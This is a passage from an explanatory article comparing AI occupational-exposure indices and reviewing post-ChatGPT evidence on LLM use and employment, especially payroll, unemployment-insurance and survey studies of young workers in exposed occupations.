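| None (alpha) | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half (beta) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full (zeta) | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The choice of row depends on whether the user wants to know about work that AI can speed up today or work that it might speed up once someone builds the software, so no experiment can determine which row is right.

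Some occupations' scores changed greatly in a version whose model weights Mouchel and colleagues fitted to Claude usage. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Court reporters, who had scored 0.96, dropped to 0.21, and general pediatricians, previously at 0.48, dropped to 0.05. The overall ranking changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the new and old scores. The 2023 ratings may therefore still be adequate for a study of hundreds of occupations, but someone advising a court reporter should not rely on either score.

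The fitting introduces its own bias. It gave about half the weight to one model, Qwen3, which assigned exposure labels least often, and it made the scores depend on the habits of Claude's users. That dependence is risky because results can change with the source of the usage data. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that changing only the platform that supplied the data changed their estimated employment effect by a factor of 1.9, and that data from one vendor's consumer and business services gave effects with opposite signs. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the unfitted version for describing what AI can do. People who work in the occupations have not checked either version, although Eloundou and her co-authors called for such validation in 2023.

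### AIOE and the older indices

Felten, Raj and Seamans's AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) uses ratings of human abilities rather than task labels. Crowd workers rated how closely each of ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, relates to each of 52 abilities, such as deductive reasoning or manual dexterity. They did not judge whether AI would save time on anything a worker does. An occupation's score is the average relatedness of its abilities, with more weight on those that O*NET lists as important to the job.

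The two approaches can therefore rate the same occupation differently. Surgery requires a lot of reasoning and memory, which raise its AIOE, but performing an operation is physical work and would be labelled E0. Two office jobs that draw on similar abilities will have a similar AIOE even if one consists of drafting letters and the other of running meetings, though their tasks would be labelled differently.

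Eloundou and colleagues write that AIOE is for the most part "not correlated" with their scores. This statement rests on a regression that tests whether AIOE adds anything after accounting for seven other measures, among them routine work, robots and suitability for machine learning. The two indices could therefore still be correlated when compared directly. AIOE added nothing statistically significant in five of six versions of the regression, and its effect in the sixth was small. The regression also used an early form of AIOE from 2018 rather than the 2021 index that most researchers now use.

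The simple correlation between GPT-4's scores and AIOE is clearly positive. Across 207 occupations, Espinal Maya's own index correlated at 0.85 with GPT-4's scores when E2 counts in full, and at 0.79 with AIOE. The correlation between GPT-4's scores and AIOE must therefore be at least 0.85 × 0.79 − √((1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.79²)) ≈ 0.35, and it could be much higher.

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that AIOE and the Eloundou scores largely capture how cognitive a job is, and that an index Michael Webb built from the text of patents does not. Espinal Maya's comparison of 11 measures gives some support, because a single dimension, on which all of them score positively, accounts for 62% of their variation. Since LLMs work with language and code, a good measure of exposure to them should give cognitive jobs higher scores. But if employment falls in exposed occupations,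 a score that mostly measures office work can't show whether the cause was AI or something else that affected office work at the same time. Rai advises researchers to control for cognitive content, and notes that the validity of the patent index is untested.

Other comparisons differ on how much the indices agree. A review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) finds that the indices agree that high-wage jobs are more exposed. Cohere's summary of the research describes individual scores as weakly or even negatively correlated. Both can be true, because indices can agree that professionals are more exposed than labourers but rank the professions differently, and because some older indices measure robots or automation in general.

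In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2025), Frank, Ahn and Moro tested these disagreeing indices against unemployment records from American states. They found that no single index predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of them did much better. They attribute this to each index capturing a different part of how technology affects jobs. A combination also has more freedom to fit past data than a single index, so its advantage needs to hold up in later years. The records run from 2010 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so the study supports combining indices but cannot show whether any of them predicts how LLMs affect employment.

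## Whether exposed jobs saw more AI use and worse employment

Data from after ChatGPT's release allow a more direct test of what the study predicted. If the 2023 labels are accurate, people should use LLMs more for exposed tasks than for unexposed ones. The study did not forecast job losses, so employment figures cannot prove it right or wrong. They can show whether prospects have worsened more for workers in exposed jobs since 2022, but not, on their own, whether LLMs are the reason.

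### What people use Claude for

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, published in March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, matched Claude conversations to O*NET tasks and looked up each task's 2023 label. E1 tasks, which score 1 on the scale behind beta, accounted for 68% of use. E0 tasks, which score 0, accounted for 3%, leaving 29% for E2.

The 2023 raters gave E1 to only about one task in seven and E0 to about half, so use leans heavily towards the tasks they expected. The 3% is weaker evidence that the labels were good, because much E0 work is physical, and bricklaying would rarely appear in a chatbot's records even if the labels were bad.

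Massenkoff and McCrory also built a score for occupations, called observed exposure. A task counts towards it only if the 2023 labels mark the task as exposed and people use Claude for it often enough at work. A task gets full credit if Claude does it automatically and half credit if a person works on it with Claude. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, while 30% of American workers, including cooks and bartenders, have jobs that score zero.

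By this measure, Claude covers 33% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, while LLMs could in theory speed up 94%. Anthropic presents the 94% as beta, but it looks too high to be beta. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) averages the 2023 scores for the same occupations and gets 0.74. For office and administrative jobs it gets 0.60, where Anthropic has 90%. Anthropic gives larger occupations more weight, but that could hardly explain such large gaps. More likely, Anthropic counted E2 tasks in full, as zeta does, and some of the 94% is work that needs added software.

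The rest of the gap has several causes. The 33% counts joint work at only half credit and leaves out any use of ChatGPT or other rivals, which Anthropic cannot see. Law and custom also keep people from using LLMs for some tasks. For example, authorising drug refills is labelled E1, but Massenkoff and McCrory never observed Claude doing it.

Massenkoff and McCrory also compared both scores with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure, but it showed no relationship with beta alone. This is only slight evidence against beta, because beta was not designed to predict job growth and the projections are themselves forecasts. Massenkoff and McCrory concede that past projections added little to a simple extension of existing trends.

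### What workers say they use AI for

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed about 14,000 American workers, rather than one company's users, in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important activities that O*NET lists for their occupation, ticked the ones they did, and then ticked those for which they regularly used generative AI. Equitable Growth helped pay for the survey.

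By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues compared rates of use with GPT-4's version of the 2023 scores and with AIOE, the index based on abilities. The correlations were:

| Score | Across occupations | Across work activities |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Beta | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Zeta | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| AIOE | 0.73 | not available |

So zeta accounts for about half of the variation in use between occupations (0.70² ≈ 0.5), a respectable result for labels that were two to three years old. AIOE accounts for at least as much without using ratings of time saved, which fits Rai's argument that both scores mostly reflect how cognitive a job is.

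Alpha's poor result is odd, given that 68% of Claude use fell on E1 tasks. One reason may be that GPT-4's E1 labels were unreliable, since they often differed from people's. Another may be that chatbots now include features, such as web search and file handling, that counted as added software in 2023. The Claude figure may also be inflated. Software that sorts conversations into tasks has the text but usually not the user's occupation, so it tends to choose generic tasks. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT to polish a contract, for example, may count as an editor. Bick and colleagues point out that over 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified under "Edit written materials or documents", a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers.

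Zeta's predictions are least accurate for clerical work. It predicts that 54% of receptionists use generative AI, but only 8% do. For medical secretaries, predicted use is 61% and actual use is 17%. Information security analysts use it more than predicted (85% against 57%). Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and fixed procedures limit clerical workers' use, while people with more autonomy can start using a chatbot on their own.

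A survey of workers can miss AI use when a company's system answers customers before any employee does. Only 30% of customer service representatives use generative AI, about half the predicted rate, yet they rank second on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure because companies increasingly send customer service work to Claude through their own software.

Use also varies widely among people in the same job. Occupation explains less than 18% of the variation in whether workers use generative AI, and zeta explains about 8%.

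### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known test against employment data uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by GPT-4's beta and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

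They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is now about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, rather than losing more of the ones they had. Base pay hardly diverged between more and less exposed jobs.

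To look for a link with AI itself, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Claude's usage data, which separate conversations in which users hand over a task from those in which they work on it with Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, by about 10% for each standard deviation of such use, but did not fall where they mostly work with Claude. A general slump in office jobs would not obviously produce that pattern. But this evidence relies on the same matching of conversations to tasks that Bick and colleagues criticise.

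The decline also appears with five other exposure measures, including AIOE. This is somewhat reassuring, because the county estimates changed sign depending on which AI did the rating. However, none of the five measures re-rates the 2023 tasks with a newer model.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses, the most serious of which concerns education. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but the estimate halves to 9 points after they adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation. The adjustment removes part of AI's real effect if LLMs replace the kind of knowledge people learn at college, but if something else hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the larger estimate wrongly attributes that harm to AI. The payroll data are not enough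 to determine which explanation is right.

Earlier trends are also a problem. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took employment below its relative level in 2018 and 2019.

The decline may also be smaller outside ADP's clients. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 2 points by 2024 and not statistically significant, compared with 13 points in ADP's payroll data over the same period. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, but differ on education, health and public administration. The 19% figure should therefore not be applied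 to the whole country.

### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

In January 2026 two economists at Google, which also sells LLMs, argued that the payroll study had identified the wrong cause. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) sorted 238 million job advertisements by the same GPT-4 beta scores and found that advertisements for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest-rate rises in four decades that March.

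They also explain why a general hiring slowdown would hit the youngest group first. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hired and dismissed nobody for a year, the 25-year-olds would leave the 22–25 group and no new 22-year-olds would arrive. That group would shrink by a quarter, while people moving up from younger groups would keep the older groups at full size. This would happen even if no employer preferred AI to junior staff. Advertisements for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which is consistent with this account.

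Frank and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from unemployment-insurance records, in a paper they revised in October 2026. They too use the 2023 scores, apparently GPT-4's beta scores, since their list gives mathematicians 1.0 and court reporters 0.96. For each of 22 broad occupation groups in each state, they estimated the monthly risk of claiming unemployment benefits between January 2015 and October 2025. Workers in exposed groups normally face much lower risk than workers in groups such as construction. That gap began to shrink in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. After the release, risk in the most exposed groups levelled off.

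Part of the rise was a return to pre-pandemic levels. In computer and mathematical occupations, the average risk rose from 2.4% in 2022 to 4.6% in 2023–25, but it had been 3.8% before the pandemic. The risk for office and administrative workers ended up at 3.2%, slightly below their earlier 3.3%.

The paper's supplement directly tests the role of interest rates. In a model that does not include differences in how rates affect exposed and unexposed groups, risk in a fully exposed group rises by about 82% relative to an unexposed one after ChatGPT's release (a coefficient of 0.261 on a base-10 logarithmic scale; 10^0.261 ≈ 1.82). When the gap between exposed and unexposed groups is allowed to vary with the federal funds rate, the Fed's main policy rate, the coefficient drops to −0.110 and is no longer statistically significant.

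This is weaker evidence against an AI effect than it sounds. The rate had been above 3% in only two months of the period before ChatGPT's release, and it stayed high for most of the time after. High rates and the availability of chatbots almost coincide, so a regression has little basis for separating their effects. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that a study which dates AI's effect from November 2022 cannot separate it from the effect of rates. The early start is harder to attribute to AI. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, became generally available in June 2022, but it could not have affected legal or clerical work.

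### The reply on interest rates

In February 2026, the payroll team answered the interest-rate argument in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rates. The jobs most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, while the interest-rate argument requires the opposite. In the August paper, adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs almost unchanged, at 17.8 percentage points compared with 17.9 before the adjustment.

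The two teams control for interest rates differently, which is why the effect vanishes in one analysis and does not change in the other. Frank and colleagues let the gap between exposed and unexposed groups move with the national rate, so their adjustment can also absorb anything else that happened while rates were high, including the spread of LLMs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid that problem by adjusting for each occupation's past sensitivity to interest rates, but their result depends on the estimates of that sensitivity. Those estimates come from before 2020, mostly reflect industries that produce goods, and do not distinguish young workers from old, so they could easily miss how the 2022 rate rises affected a junior analyst.

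The timing strengthens the reply, because the youth gap kept widening until at least June 2026 even as rates stabilised and then fell. The effect of a temporary rate shock should have faded by then, although a long spell of weak hiring could still keep the youngest group small.

The payroll team also accepts that factors other than AI probably explain at least part of the fall before 2024. When they compare workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of the firm's general troubles, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. AI is also a more plausible cause of a decline that starts then, because businesses had few tools for building LLMs into their own systems before 2023. Using the government's monthly household survey, Anthropic's researchers similarly found that, from 2024, fewer people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in occupations with high observed exposure. Across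 the whole period since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which they started such jobs was 14% lower than in 2022, a result that is only just statistically significant. The researchers found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

### How both sets of findings can hold

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once it is clear what each study counts:

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Frank and colleagues |
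|---|---|---|
| Outcome | People in work | People claiming unemployment benefits |
| Age | 22–25, compared with older groups | All ages together |
| Occupations | More than 600 | 22 broad groups |
| Data end | June 2026 | October 2025 |

Suppose a software company stops hiring graduates but dismisses nobody. The payroll study records a decline as the number of young developers there falls. But the graduates it would have hired may never enter the insurance records, because they often have no recent job that would entitle them to benefits. Even if some did, workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so a change confined to them would barely move an average for all ages. Broad occupational groups also combine different jobs. Computer and mathematical occupations, for example, range from user support staff, with a score of 0.59, to mathematicians.

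A disagreement about young people remains. Frank and colleagues also studied LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates of 2021 and 2022 were already taking fewer of the most exposed jobs than earlier graduates had, months before ChatGPT's release. They were under-represented in well-paid jobs too, so the pattern was not specific to jobs exposed to LLMs. This suggests that graduates' problems began with something other than LLMs. But the profiles record job starts only up to December 2024, so they can't rule out that LLMs made those problems worse from 2024, when the payroll study's stricter estimates begin to show an effect.

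Exposure scores can't resolve this, because they do not show who uses AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard came closer by surveying Danish workers about their chatbot use and linking the answers to administrative records. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, they found in 2025 that chatbots had essentially no effect on earnings or hours. Early-career employment had fallen in Denmark too, but they did not attribute the fall to AI. Frank and colleagues report that a second round in July 2026 again found no measurable effect on earnings, even though nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots was using them. These results are good evidence that using a chatbot has not yet changed what the average Danish worker earns, but they are less informative about American graduates who were never hired.
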